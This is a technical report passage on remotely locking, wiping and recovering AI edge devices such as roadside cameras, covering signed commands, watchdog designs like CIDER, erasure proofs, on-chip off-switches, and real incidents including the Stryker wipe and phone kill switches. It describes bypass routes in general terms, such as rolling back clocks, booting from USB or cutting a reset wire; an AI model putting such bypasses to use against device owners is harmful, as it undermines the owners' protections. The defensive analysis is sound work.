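A lease that expires on a set date depends on the camera's clock being correct. A thief who can repeatedly set the clock back can keep the lease from expiring. An attacker could also forge network time signals to move the clocks of legitimate cameras forward, making thousands of leases expire at once.

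One remedy is to count elapsed time in hardware that the operating system can't change. Either the counter has to survive a power cut, which requires a battery or protected storage, or the camera has to treat every restart as the end of its lease. Ending the lease at every restart is safer against thieves, but if a thunderstorm cut both power and the mobile network, every affected camera would have to wait for the network before it could work again.

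### What a safe command needs

A remote lock is also a weapon for anyone who can send the command. A command to lock camera 4,217 therefore needs at least four protections:

- **A signature.** The camera checks it with a public key that its ordinary software can't replace. Otherwise anyone on the network could switch the camera off.
- **A device identity.** The signed message must name camera 4,217. Without the name, an attacker who intercepted the command could send it to the other 9,999 cameras.
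- **Protection against replay.** A vandal could record a valid lock command and send it again after the authority had repaired the camera, and a thief could do the same with an old unlock command. The camera can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number for each command, or by accepting only a counter higher than the last. A counter lets the authority send a command without hearing from the camera first, but it has to sit in storage that an attacker can't roll back.
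- **Approval by more than one person.** This limits what a single insider, or an intruder with one stolen password, can do.

It is safer for the camera itself to require signatures from, for example, two of three keyholders. If a server instead collects two approvals and then signs the command with a single key, an intruder on that server can skip the approvals. The authority could also have the server refuse to lock more than 50 cameras a day without a further approval, which would limit the effect of honest mistakes.

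These protections matter because management accounts are attractive targets. Rasa Jurgutytė, a researcher quoted in Cybernews' *Microsoft’s remote lock feature isn’t the kill switch you hoped for*, warns that an attacker with the right account could lock 300 laptops at once, or only those of particular executives. Earlier in 2026, attackers broke into the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company.

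### Microsoft's remote lock

Jurgutytė was commenting on a feature that Microsoft previewed in November 2026. An administrator adds a missing Windows computer to a group in Intune, and the computer locks at its next check-in. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft previews remote lock for lost or stolen Windows devices* (2026), the computer signs out every user and hides the sign-in options. The lock stays on if the computer restarts or loses its network connection. No password, PIN or local administrator account can remove it, because the unlock instruction has to come through Intune.

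A laptop that a thief keeps offline from the start never receives the lock. The administrator can see this because the feature reports one of four states: unlocked, locked, lock pending or error. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11, blocco remoto con Intune senza cancellare tutti i dati* lists these states and reports that Microsoft said in March 2025 that it had no plans for such a lock on Windows.

The bigger weakness is that the lock covers only the installed copy of Windows. A thief can still start the recovery environment or Safe Mode, or boot another operating system from a USB drive. Microsoft recommends keeping BitLocker on so that the data stays encrypted, but the Berlin researchers defeated BitLocker's default setting in under ten minutes by resetting a discrete TPM. Even with strong encryption, a thief could presumably wipe the disk and use or sell the laptop.

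In an online question session, Microsoft (2025) said Windows had lacked a lock because Windows devices don't have the hardware features that other types of device partly rely on for locking. By contrast, an event page by Poulsen (2025) describes a planned Intune feature that sets a password on a managed Mac's recovery system. Without that password, a user can't start recovery mode to reinstall the operating system and escape remote management.

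A roadside camera should check the lock early in the boot chain, in code that secure boot protects, and its USB recovery mode should check it too. If the lock were inside the vision program, someone could easily bypass it by loading different software.

The Windows lock also leaves the computer on the network and the user's account valid on other machines, so an administrator has to disable the account separately. A locked camera would likewise need its credentials revoked, in case the thief had already copied them.

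### A watchdog that malware cannot reset

Locking a hijacked camera stops the damage but leaves the road without a camera. The authority would usually prefer to replace the malicious software and return the camera to service. But malware with full control of the camera can block an update or falsely report that it was installed.

Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, designed a system called CIDER to overcome this. They say that a server dominates a device if it can force the device to run any chosen code within a bounded time. In their example of a traffic-control system, the time might be an hour, and the code might be repaired firmware or a simple routine that flashes red lights.

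Many devices already contain a watchdog timer, which restarts the machine if the software freezes. Healthy software keeps resetting the timer to show that it is still running, but malware can do the same. CIDER's authenticated watchdog timer accepts only extensions that the server has signed. The process works like this:

1. After a reset, a small boot program runs before anything else. It derives the device's keys with DICE and then closes the latch that hides the chip's secret until the next reset.
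2. The boot program looks for a boot ticket, the server's signed permission to start the current firmware once. The ticket contains a random number from the previous start, so an old ticket doesn't work.
3. With a valid ticket, the boot program protects its own code from changes, starts the timer and hands over to the firmware. Without one, it starts a recovery program that contacts the server for a ticket or for new firmware, and then resets the device.
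4. The running firmware regularly requests a deferral ticket from the server and passes it to the timer, which adds the stated number of seconds.
5. If the server refuses a ticket, or malware never requests one, the timer runs out and forces a reset.

In this design, the end of the lease triggers a repair. Uncompromised firmware can read how much time is left, so it can put the machine in a safe state first or restart it when it is less busy.

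Xu and colleagues built the timer from a separate microcontroller that costs less than $3 in bulk, or under $30,000 for the camera fleet. They tested the system on three boards. The most powerful, a four-core HummingBoard Edge, normally reached its firmware in 0.98 seconds. This rose to 1.25 seconds with a boot ticket, 6.42 seconds when the board had to fetch one, and 15.6 seconds when it also had to install a patch. That patch was only four kilobytes, so a full software image for a Jetson would take far longer over a mobile network. On all three boards, fetching a deferral ticket every minute slowed other programs by less than 1% on average.

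The team ran ordinary software on the boards for up to a day and saw no interference, but they did not report trying to break the system. Their security argument relies on an analysis of about 23,000 lines of code, of which only the cryptographic library has a formal proof. The recovery program's network code is the most exposed part, so the boot program treats it as untrusted and restricts it with the same latches and timer as the firmware.

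Boot tickets save time but weaken the time limit, because compromised firmware that already holds one can survive another reset. If the last deferral lasted seven days and a reset also set the timer to seven days, a hijacked camera could run for up to 14 days after the server's last ticket. Xu and colleagues recommend a shorter timer to compensate, such as one day.

They also assume that nobody can block the network indefinitely. They cite the security company Symantec, which found that less than 1% of network-flooding attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than a day. The figure is old and doesn't cover outages caused by storms or broken masts. During a long outage, the device can either wait or start a protected "safe mode" with its network connection off. In safe mode, a lift could keep moving passengers without remote diagnostics. Waiting matters less for a camera whose alerts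 need the network anyway.

CIDER defends only against remote attackers. A thief who has the camera could cut the wire that carries the reset signal, so the design suits hijacked cameras still on their poles much better than stolen ones.

### What came after CIDER

*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) later moved the watchdog into TrustZone, Arm's technology for building a TEE, so the device doesn't need a separate timer chip. *GAROTA* (2021) lets hardware events other than a timer force trusted code to run on a small microcontroller, even if malware controls the rest of the software. The trigger can be a network interface, in which case malware could no longer ignore a pushed command that had reached the device.

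*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) disputes the claim that CIDER and Lazarus provide unconditional recovery. A device without valid tickets keeps resetting, so an attacker can easily disable it by tampering with the tickets. A flaw in the trusted firmware could also let an attacker block the recovery process.

The 2024 paper proposes two additional boot modes for the hardware that Lazarus uses. In one, the device works out whether a network fault or an attack on its software caused the disruption. In the other, it runs a minimal version of its application until the attack ends. In a test under network attack, availability rose from 1.66% to 99.95%. The 99.95% includes time in the minimal mode. If a camera's minimal mode recorded video without running the vision model, the authority might not count the camera as available.

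### Proving that a device erased its memory

After the authority sends an erase command, it needs to know whether the camera carried it out. A blog post, *Understanding Windows Remote Wipe Failures in Microsoft Intune*, warns that a computer can appear wiped in Intune but still work if it loses its connection partway through. Malware could also report a successful erasure without deleting anything.

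*PURE* (2019) extends VRASED, the formally verified attestation design for small microcontrollers, so that a device can prove an erasure, an update or a reset. *Obtaining Provably Secure Services from Formally Verified Remote Attestation* (Tsudik, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2019) explains how. To prove an erasure, the verifier names a region of memory and sends a random challenge. The device's ordinary software fills the region with zeros, and VRASED's protected program then measures it. The verifier compares the response with the one it expects for a region full of zeros. The software that does the erasing doesn't need to be trusted, because even one leftover byte would make the response wrong. Proving an update works the same way, with the new software in place of the zeros.

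Proving that a device has reset takes one more circuit. The protected program computes a keyed hash (HMAC) over the challenge and a code that means "reset". Normally the processor can leave this program only through its last instruction, and VRASED resets the chip if it leaves anywhere else. During a reset request, the added circuit resets the chip even if the processor leaves through the last instruction. The HMAC code provably finishes, so the processor must eventually leave the program and the chip must reset. After the restart, any software can send the stored response, since only the protected program could have computed it.

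These additions increased VRASED's hardware and software by less than 1% and its running time by less than 2%. Tsudik and colleagues suggest that the device first prove that it has the new software, then that it has erased its data memory, which might contain malware, and finally that it has reset.

Their slides state that this leaves the device free of malware, then add "Or do they???" The likely gap is the time between the two proofs. Malware could hide in data memory during the first proof, then copy itself over the new software and clear the data memory before the second. A single measurement of both memories would prevent this.

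PURE can prove that a device erased memory, but it can't force the device to do so, because malware can always ignore the request. If no proof arrives, the authority should treat the secrets as exposed. The proof covers only the memory that the verifier names, so it can't show whether a thief has already copied the model.

The camera's Jetson is too large for PURE, and checking gigabytes of storage for zeros would be slow. Encrypting the storage and erasing only the key would be quicker. But if the key is in a firmware TPM whose state is stored in an ordinary flash chip, a thief who copied that state before the erasure might be able to restore the key.

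### Off-switches spread through a chip

If a camera has a single lock, an attacker can concentrate on one place, such as the wire from CIDER's timer. Petrie proposes putting thousands of locks inside each AI accelerator, a processor that data centres use to train and run large models. Each lock, called a security block, controls a small but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data.

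A block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it to the chip's authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases the allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A brief voltage change that fools one block is unlikely to fool thousands of separate ones, especially if they make their checks at random times. The blocks hold only a public key, so the chip contains no secret to extract. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share would be:

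10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Petrie also sketches blocks that would stay secure even if the cryptography were broken. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. A monthly licence must supply 50 of these bits, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded every licence would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, 2^25 guesses would take roughly a year.

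Each authorisation would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. That is enough for about 640 blocks at 16 bytes each, so a chip with 10,000 separate blocks would need about 160 kilobytes. Petrie worries that the owner of an isolated data centre might suspect that the numbers contain stolen data. The traffic would be trivial for the road authority, whose whole fleet would send 100 megabytes a day if each camera sent 10 kilobytes.

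The proposal exists only on paper, and nobody has reported building or attacking such a chip. It is also not aimed at edge devices, since Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more accelerators. The exchange of a random number for a signed licence would suit a camera well, but the rest of the design is harder to adapt.

Only the chip's designer can add the blocks, so neither the road authority nor its camera maker could add them to a Jetson. New hardware takes years to design, and replacing the devices already in use takes longer. The allowance is also zero at power-on, so a camera that restarted during a network outage would stop working, whereas a data centre would probably still have backup power and a second connection.

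Counting operations avoids the problem of a false clock, but an allowance measured in operations is not a time limit. Suppose a camera processes 30 frames a second and gets enough allowance for seven days:

30 × 86,400 × 7 ≈ 18.1 million frames

A thief who kept the camera powered and processed one frame a second could make the same allowance last 210 days.

An off-switch makes a stolen chip less useful, but it doesn't protect the model, which a thief could copy and run on another computer. It also doesn't stop someone from replacing the whole chip. Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps a controlled chip in a military drone for an ordinary one.

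### How each design fails

| Design | Blocked signal | False clock | Stolen signing key or account | Lost server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed command | The device keeps running | No effect, unless commands have an expiry date | The thief can lock or erase any device | Nobody can lock or unlock anything |
| Lease with an end date | Stolen and sound devices both stop | Set back, it keeps a stolen device running; set forward, it stops sound ones | The thief can renew a stolen device forever | The fleet stops as the leases end |
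| CIDER's watchdog | The device resets, then waits or runs in safe mode | The timer has no date to change, but a thief could slow its clock signal | The thief can choose the software on every device | Devices wait or stay in safe mode |
| PURE's proof of erasure | No proof arrives | No effect | A thief with a device's secret key can fake its proofs | Nobody can check the proof |
| Embedded off-switch | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | No effect | The thief can issue unlimited licences | Chips stop until the authoriser returns |
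| Microsoft's remote lock | An unlocked computer stays usable; a locked one stays locked | No effect, since the lock has no end date | The intruder can lock many computers | Locked computers stay locked |

A stolen key does the most harm in CIDER, because the server's signature can also authorise a change of owner. A thief with that key could install a new public key on all 10,000 cameras and shut the authority out. On Petrie's chips, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after a theft.

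Losing the only copy of a key is just as serious. If the authoriser's keys were destroyed, Petrie's chips would never run again. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy gives a thief another target. Requiring any two of three keys reduces both risks, because the authority can lose one key and carry on, while a thief who steals one can't sign anything. Petrie also suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips. If a fleet had ten batches of 1,000 cameras each, losing all of one batch's keys or having them stolen would affect a tenth of the fleet.

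## What happened when devices were disabled remotely

The cases below involve laptops, phones, farm machines, cars, household gadgets, buses and solar equipment. Most of the devices ran no AI and few relied on remote attestation, but the cases are still the best evidence of who disables devices in practice and what follows. Nearly all are observations rather than experiments, so other changes at the time may explain part of each result.

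| Case | Who gave the order | Means | Devices stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stryker, 2026 | Intruders | The wipe command in Stryker's own management service | 40,000 laptops, plus phones; other counts are higher |
| Stolen phones, since 2013 | Owners | A lock that the maker's server enforces | Not published |
| Melitopol, 2022 | The dealer or the maker | A remote lock | Some of 27 farm machines |
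| Car loans | Lenders | A device wired to the starter | Unknown; lenders had fitted about two million by 2014 |
| Server closures | Makers | Ending a service that the product needs | Every unit of the product |
| Buses and inverters | Nobody, for the buses; a supplier, for some inverters | Update channels and other remote connections | No buses; an unknown number of inverters |

### The Stryker wipe

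Stryker, the medical technology company, managed its office computers and many employees' phones through Microsoft's Intune. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, relays an account that an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. Intruders took over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest privileges, and sent Intune's wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC on 11 March 2026. That is a rate of:

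80,000 ÷ 180 minutes ≈ 444 devices a minute

At that speed, the road authority's 10,000 cameras would last less than 23 minutes.

The number of devices is disputed. The attackers, who call themselves Handala, claimed more than 200,000 systems, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Stryker gave no figure at first, but in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Kevin Lobo mentions 40,000 wiped laptops and says people also lost the contents of their phones. His figure and the 80,000 may both be right, since his covers only laptops. The attackers' claim has the least support, and they had a reason to exaggerate.

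The attack wiped employees' personal phones if they had Microsoft Outlook installed, according to an Irish newspaper report quoted by Krebs on Security. An employee who enrolls a phone to read work email may not realise that an administrator can then erase it.

On the day of the attack, Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reported a global disruption to the company's Microsoft systems and no sign of malware. Stryker corrected the second point on 23 March, when its *Customer Updates* (2026) said that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. If the account of the wipe is right, a standard management feature caused the damage, not this file.

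The US Justice Department says that Iran's intelligence ministry ran the website on which Handala claimed the attack. According to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026), a spokesperson also said that an FBI affidavit asserted probable cause to believe that Handala's operators took part in the attack. No court has tested that allegation at trial.

Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. MedTech Dive reports that its sales grew 2.6% in the quarter, compared with 10% to 12% in every quarter of 2025. Stryker did not give a total for the lost sales and expected to recover most of them later in the year, so the quarterly figure probably overstates the lasting loss.

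Stryker's medical products kept working. The company says they run on separate systems, some of them with other cloud providers. But late shipments of personalised implants forced hospitals to reschedule some patients' operations. Stryker also heard that some hospitals and record-keeping companies might have stopped accepting data from its defibrillators, which the attack had not affected. Customers may disconnect all of their devices if they can't tell which ones are safe.

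### Whether attestation would have helped

Attestation on the laptops would not have prevented the wipe. The command came from the genuine management service, under an account with the right permissions, and each laptop carried it out as designed. An attestation quote taken a minute earlier would have shown approved software.

Attestation might have helped at the administrator's login. If the service had accepted administrator logins only from company computers that could produce a valid quote, someone who typed a stolen password into their own laptop would have been refused. But the check would have passed if the intruders were working through the administrator's own computer with its boot software unchanged, or had taken over a session after the login. It is unclear from Stryker's public statements how the intruders got the account.

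A week after the attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to give each administrator as few permissions as possible, use login methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices or changing administrators' roles. If role changes didn't need approval, intruders who could create a new administrator could use that account to approve their own wipes.

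These measures apply to any kind of managed device. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* quotes CISA as saying that the principles apply to other management software. A camera fleet is probably at more risk than an office in one respect, because a camera has no user who might notice a strange message and unplug it. A cap on the number of devices that one approval can disable, such as the limit of 50 cameras a day suggested earlier, would have reduced the harm at Stryker more than any improvement to the laptops.

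### Phone locks and theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When someone erases a locked iPhone and tries to set it up again, the phone contacts Apple's server, which won't activate it without the owner's password. Keeping the phone offline therefore doesn't help a thief who wants to sell it as a working phone.

Thefts fell soon afterwards. From January 2013 to December 2014, New York police recorded 16% fewer phone robberies and 25% fewer iPhone robberies, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. In San Francisco, phone robberies fell 27% and iPhone robberies fell 40%. The officials who announced these figures had campaigned for the lock and credited it with the whole decline.

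However, crime in general was falling too. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% over the same period. A fairer estimate compares phone thefts with what they would have been if they had followed that trend:

iPhones: (1 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.77, or 23% fewer than expected

All smartphones: (1 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.94, or 6% fewer than expected

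The 22% includes phone thefts, so these estimates are slightly too low. They also don't account for changes in iPhone ownership. Even so, the gap between 23% and 6% suggests that the lock protected iPhone owners much more than it reduced phone theft overall.

One reason may be that thieves switched to other phones. New York's attorney general drew that conclusion in 2014 when Samsung thefts rose as iPhone thefts fell, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). In London, iPhone thefts fell by 24% within months while Samsung thefts rose by 3%, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*. The rise would have fully offset the fall only if thieves had been stealing eight times as many Samsungs as iPhones, so switching probably cancelled only part of the gain.

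### Why the thefts came back

The decline did not last in London. The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts* lists thefts and robberies separately. Their combined total rose 21%, from 67,146 in 2023 to 81,374 in 2024, ten years after Apple introduced its lock.

Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, found that reprogramming, easy resale and smuggling abroad had weakened the older practice of banning stolen phones from mobile networks. He expected the same to happen with any lock that someone could undo.

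Thieves found ways around the lock. Some tricked victims into revealing their codes, according to heise online's *Smartphone thefts in London*, and others sold the phones for parts, which led Apple to extend the lock to individual components. London's police say people abroad were reactivating about 80% of the stolen phones. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* reports that one smuggling network may have sent up to 40,000 stolen phones to China.

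In June 2026 the police and Apple announced a stronger lock, which a software update switches on by default. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, said in LBC's *'You need to give up'* that reactivations had fallen to 20% or less, which would be a drop of three-quarters. But recently stolen phones have had less time to reach a foreign workshop than those stolen earlier, so some may still be reactivated. A fair comparison would count reactivations within a fixed period, such as 90 days after each theft.

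The lower reactivation rate hasn't yet produced a visible drop in thefts beyond the existing trend. LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'* gives police figures for January to May, and Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* gives them for January to August. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate for the three months around and after the announcement:

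| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | About 32,500 | About 25,800 | −20.6% |
| June to August | About 16,600 | About 14,000 | About −16% |
| January to August | 49,136 | 39,793 | −19% |

Thefts were falling a little faster before June than afterwards, so something other than the new lock probably caused much of the fall. This doesn't show that the lock failed, because some phones may have received the update before June, and thieves may take longer than three months to learn that buyers will pay less.

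Policing could also explain the fall in phone thefts. London's Metropolitan Police used drones and electric bikes to chase thieves, seized more than 3,500 illegally modified e-bikes and e-scooters, and broke up smuggling groups. They announced over 700 arrests in a single month in *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The new lock and the arrests came in the same year, so citywide theft totals can't separate their effects. Comparing thefts of phones with and without the lock in each district would separate them better.

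Locking stolen phones did little to return them to their owners. Of the 587,498 phones stolen in most of London between 2017 and February 2024, police recovered 13,998, or 2.4%. An authority that locks a stolen camera should therefore budget for a replacement.

A lock also deters only thieves who know about it and want to sell the device. Someone who steals cameras to resell their Jetson boards might stop once buyers learn that the boards won't start, or might move on to another city's cameras. A thief who wants the AI model stored on the board will not care what happens to the board afterwards.

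### The farm machines from Melitopol

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Satellite positioning equipment on the machines showed that some had travelled more than 1,000 km to Chechnya. When the people holding the combine harvesters tried to use them, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

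The account came from a local businessman who asked CNN not to name him. It does not establish whether the dealer or the maker sent the lock, or how many of the 27 machines it reached. The lock apparently stopped the harvesters from working but did not bring them back. The same source said the holders were looking for someone to bypass it and could sell the machines for parts if that failed.

It may have been possible to bypass the remote lock. In August 2022 the security researcher Sick Codes showed how to take full control of the display computer in some Deere tractors by working directly on its circuit board. The demonstration did not unlock a stolen harvester, but thieves who keep a machine for a winter have the same kind of physical access to its electronics.

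Melitopol is the clearest case here of a remote lock denying a hostile holder the use of valuable machinery, but it is one anecdote from one source. It could also reasonably worry Deere's customers, because it suggests that someone outside the farm can stop a harvester and that an intruder in the same system might do so during the harvest.

### Cars that stop when a payment is late

Some lenders who finance cars for people with poor credit install a starter-interrupt device in the car. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender sends a signal and the car will not start. The New York Times estimated in 2014 that about two million cars in the United States had one.

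The design has a sensible safe state because it blocks the next start and should leave a running engine alone. Borrowers still told the newspaper of harm. A parked car that won't start is safe for people nearby, but it can be unsafe for the person who needs it. A mother in Las Vegas, a few days behind on her payments, could not drive her feverish daughter to hospital. Others said that their cars had shut down while idling or on the road, which the devices' makers say cannot happen.

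Errors in the lender's records cause a different kind of failure. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued USASF Servicing, a company that handled car loans. The bureau alleged that the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including when borrowers were not in default, and had wrongly sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times. The devices presumably worked as intended. Attestation would not have caught the mistake because the wrong information was in the lender's records.

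A smaller case from 2010 resembles Stryker. A man who had lost his job at a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. The dealer at first blamed mechanical faults. Because the cars belonged to many separate people, nobody realized for days that the failures had one cause. A road authority would see a mass failure on one screen, but it could also mistake an attack for a bad update.

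The best evidence that such locks achieve their owner's purpose comes from solar panels. *Digital Collateral*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports a randomised experiment in Uganda with loans for school fees. Some borrowers secured their loans with a home solar system that the lender could switch off remotely if they stopped paying. This security lowered their default rate by 19 percentage points. Because the type of loan was assigned at random, a change in the economy or in policing can't explain the difference, although it might for the phones.

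The result is evidence that remote locks can influence a person who has the device, wants to keep using it, and can get it unlocked by paying. A thief or hijacker can't end the lock by paying, so the result is little evidence of how well a lock would protect the cameras.

### When the maker closes the server

A product may also stop working because its maker ends a service it needs. On 31 December 2024, Magic Leap closed the cloud services for its Magic Leap One headset, which cost $2,295 when it went on sale in 2018. The company warned owners that the device would stop working. In 2016, Nest ended the service for Revolv, a $300 hub that controlled home lights and locks.

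In December 2024 Embodied ran out of money and told owners of Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, that the robot would soon stop working because it depended on language models in the cloud. The company later released software that let owners run their own substitute server. In February 2025 Humane ended the service behind its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, after agreeing to sell most of its assets to HP, and the pins lost nearly all their functions.

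These shutdowns happened without a command or an attacker. Moxie and the AI Pin stopped working because their models ran on remote servers, which limits the comparison with edge devices. A roadside camera that holds its own model could keep detecting stopped lorries after its maker went bankrupt. Adding a lease or a server-held model key removes that advantage. A camera that has to request its key after every restart depends on the server as much as Moxie did, even though it stores the model itself.

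Buyers often can't judge this risk in advance. The US Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages of 184 connected products in 2024 and found that nearly 89% did not state how long the maker would provide software updates. The authority can avoid the worst outcome by running the attestation and key servers itself, or by requiring the supplier to hand over everything needed to run them before the supplier shuts them down.

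Abandoned hardware can also lead to attacks on hardware still in use, as Katze's path from a Magic Leap One to Tesla's computers showed.

### Buses and inverters that somebody could stop

In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, drove two electric buses into a disused mine, where no outside signal could interfere, and examined their connections. One bus came from Yutong, a Chinese company, and the other from VDL, a Dutch company. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

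Ruter found that Yutong could disable a bus remotely, but did not report that it had ever done so. This capability is common, because any maker that can update a vehicle's critical software remotely can probably disable the vehicle. Attestation would not expose such access as an attack, since the update program is part of the approved software. Removing the bus's SIM card would cut off the maker's access, but would also stop remote security fixes.

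The evidence on solar inverters is more mixed. An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the current that the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese-made inverters. Its two unnamed sources did not identify the makers or say how many inverters they had examined. An undocumented radio could bypass the owner's firewall, but it might also be an ordinary part the maker reused from another model. As with the wallet implants, boot measurements would probably not reveal it.

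Reuters reported that somebody in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, during a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not determine how many inverters stopped working. The motive appears to have been sales territories, and nothing in the report suggests an attempt to disrupt the grid. The owners had no part in the dispute but still lost the use of their inverters.

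The findings on buses and undocumented radios show who could carry out a hostile shutdown, but not how likely one is. The road authority could run Ruter's test on one of its own cameras by placing it in a shielded room, recording every connection it attempts, and asking the supplier which of those connections can change the firmware.

### What carries over to the cameras

The Stryker and Austin dealer cases apply most directly to AI edge devices. In both, an intruder used a real account to send valid commands, and the devices executed them. A camera that checks its boot software perfectly would do the same unless it had its own rules about whose commands to accept and how many people must approve them.

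Recovery would be harder for cameras than for office computers. An employee can hand a wiped laptop to a technician, who can restore dozens a day at one desk. If a wipe removed the software that lets a camera repair itself, someone would have to visit every pole. At ten cameras a day, the authority would need 50 technicians to restore all 10,000 in:

10,000 ÷ (50 × 10) = 20 working days

Restoring the cameras by hand would take 50 technicians four calendar weeks, about a week longer than Stryker's factories were down. Few road authorities have 50 technicians to spare, and five would need 200 working days. A protected recovery image on each camera would therefore help the authority more than it would have helped Stryker.

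The cameras could also fail less visibly than a car that won't start or a laptop that goes blank, which the user notices at once. A vision model that has stopped looks the same to the authority as one watching an empty road, because neither sends alerts. Unless the cameras regularly signal that the model is running, the authority may not learn that they are off until a lorry breaks down in a tunnel and nobody closes the lane.

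## When a device should be disabled, and who should decide

Suppose the tamper sensor on camera 4,217 raises an alarm. Before disabling the camera, the road authority needs to know how likely the alarm is to be real. Because break-ins are rare, that likelihood can be very low even if the sensor is accurate.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

The following figures are invented for illustration. Intruders open five of the 10,000 cameras a year, the sensor detects 95% of intrusions, and each camera raises one false alarm per 100 years of operation:

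Real alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 a year

False alarms: 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 a year

Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 100) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 alarms would therefore come from cameras that nobody has touched. The assumed false alarm rate is optimistic, since none of the published radio or PUF experiments ran long enough to demonstrate a rate that low. If each camera averaged one false alarm per year, about one alarm in 2,100 would be real.

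A sensor that caught every intrusion would raise the share of real alarms only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 8.7%. The share also depends on how common intrusions are. If a gang started stealing cameras and intrusions rose to 50 a year, 32% of the original sensor's alarms would be real. The authority should therefore revise its estimate when crime changes, and not rely on the supplier's figures alone.

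### When disabling is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Disabling the camera is worthwhile when:

p × (loss avoided) > (1 − p) × (cost of stopping a sound device)

With the figures above, disabling is worthwhile only if it avoids a loss of more than 100 ÷ 4.75 ≈ 21 times the cost of stopping an uncompromised camera. If stopping one costs $200 in lost coverage and a technician's visit, disabling has to save more than about $4,200 per real alarm.

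The loss avoided by disabling a device includes only damage that disabling can still prevent. If a thief has already copied the vision model from a camera, erasing the model prevents no loss. Erasing it also prevents little if the thief could get the same model from a second-hand camera. Disabling an uncompromised camera does little harm on a road where neighbouring cameras cover the same stretch, but may do a great deal of harm if it is the only camera in a tunnel.

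A second signal can change the answer completely. Suppose a neighbouring camera shows somebody at the pole in 80% of real intrusions, but during only 2% of false alarms. When both signals appear, the odds become:

(4.75 ÷ 100) × (0.80 ÷ 0.02) = 1.9 to 1, or about 66%

Disabling is now worthwhile if the loss it avoids is at least just over half the cost of stopping an uncompromised camera. But if the authority acts only when both signals appear, it will respond to 3.8 of the five intrusions a year instead of 4.75. An intruder who knows the rule will also try to stay out of the neighbour's view.

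The second signal also has to be independent of whatever causes false alarms. Loss of contact is a poor choice because a thunderstorm can both set off a tamper sensor and cut the mobile link. If half of all false alarms came with a loss of contact, the two signals together would raise the probability only to about 7%.

The authority can apply the same reasoning to each possible response and choose the one with the highest expected benefit, p × (loss avoided) − (1 − p) × (cost if the alarm is false). The dollar amounts here are invented too:

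| Response | Loss avoided if real | Cost if false | Expected benefit, tamper alarm alone | Expected benefit, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a technician | $3,000 | $100 | +$41 | +$1,931 |
| Erase the keys | $8,000 | $400 | −$19 | +$5,103 |
| Destroy the board | $8,500 | $2,000 | −$1,524 | +$4,879 |

With the tamper alarm alone, sending a technician is the only worthwhile response. With both signals, erasing the keys is best, and destroying the board is worse because it prevents little extra loss. The fleet would produce about 105 alarms a year, which a technician visiting ten cameras a day could check in 11 working days.

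The calculation treats each alarm separately, which is wrong when many arrive together. If 400 cameras fail attestation in the hour after an update, the update is the likely cause. Stopping them all would also do more than 400 times as much harm as stopping one, because neighbouring cameras could no longer cover each other's areas.

### Matching the response to the signal

The authority will usually have several kinds of evidence to act on, each with its own innocent explanations.

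| Signal | Likely innocent cause | First response | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale measurement: the last good quote is too old | Weak mobile coverage or a busy server | Request a new quote | Repeated refusals while the camera still sends other traffic |
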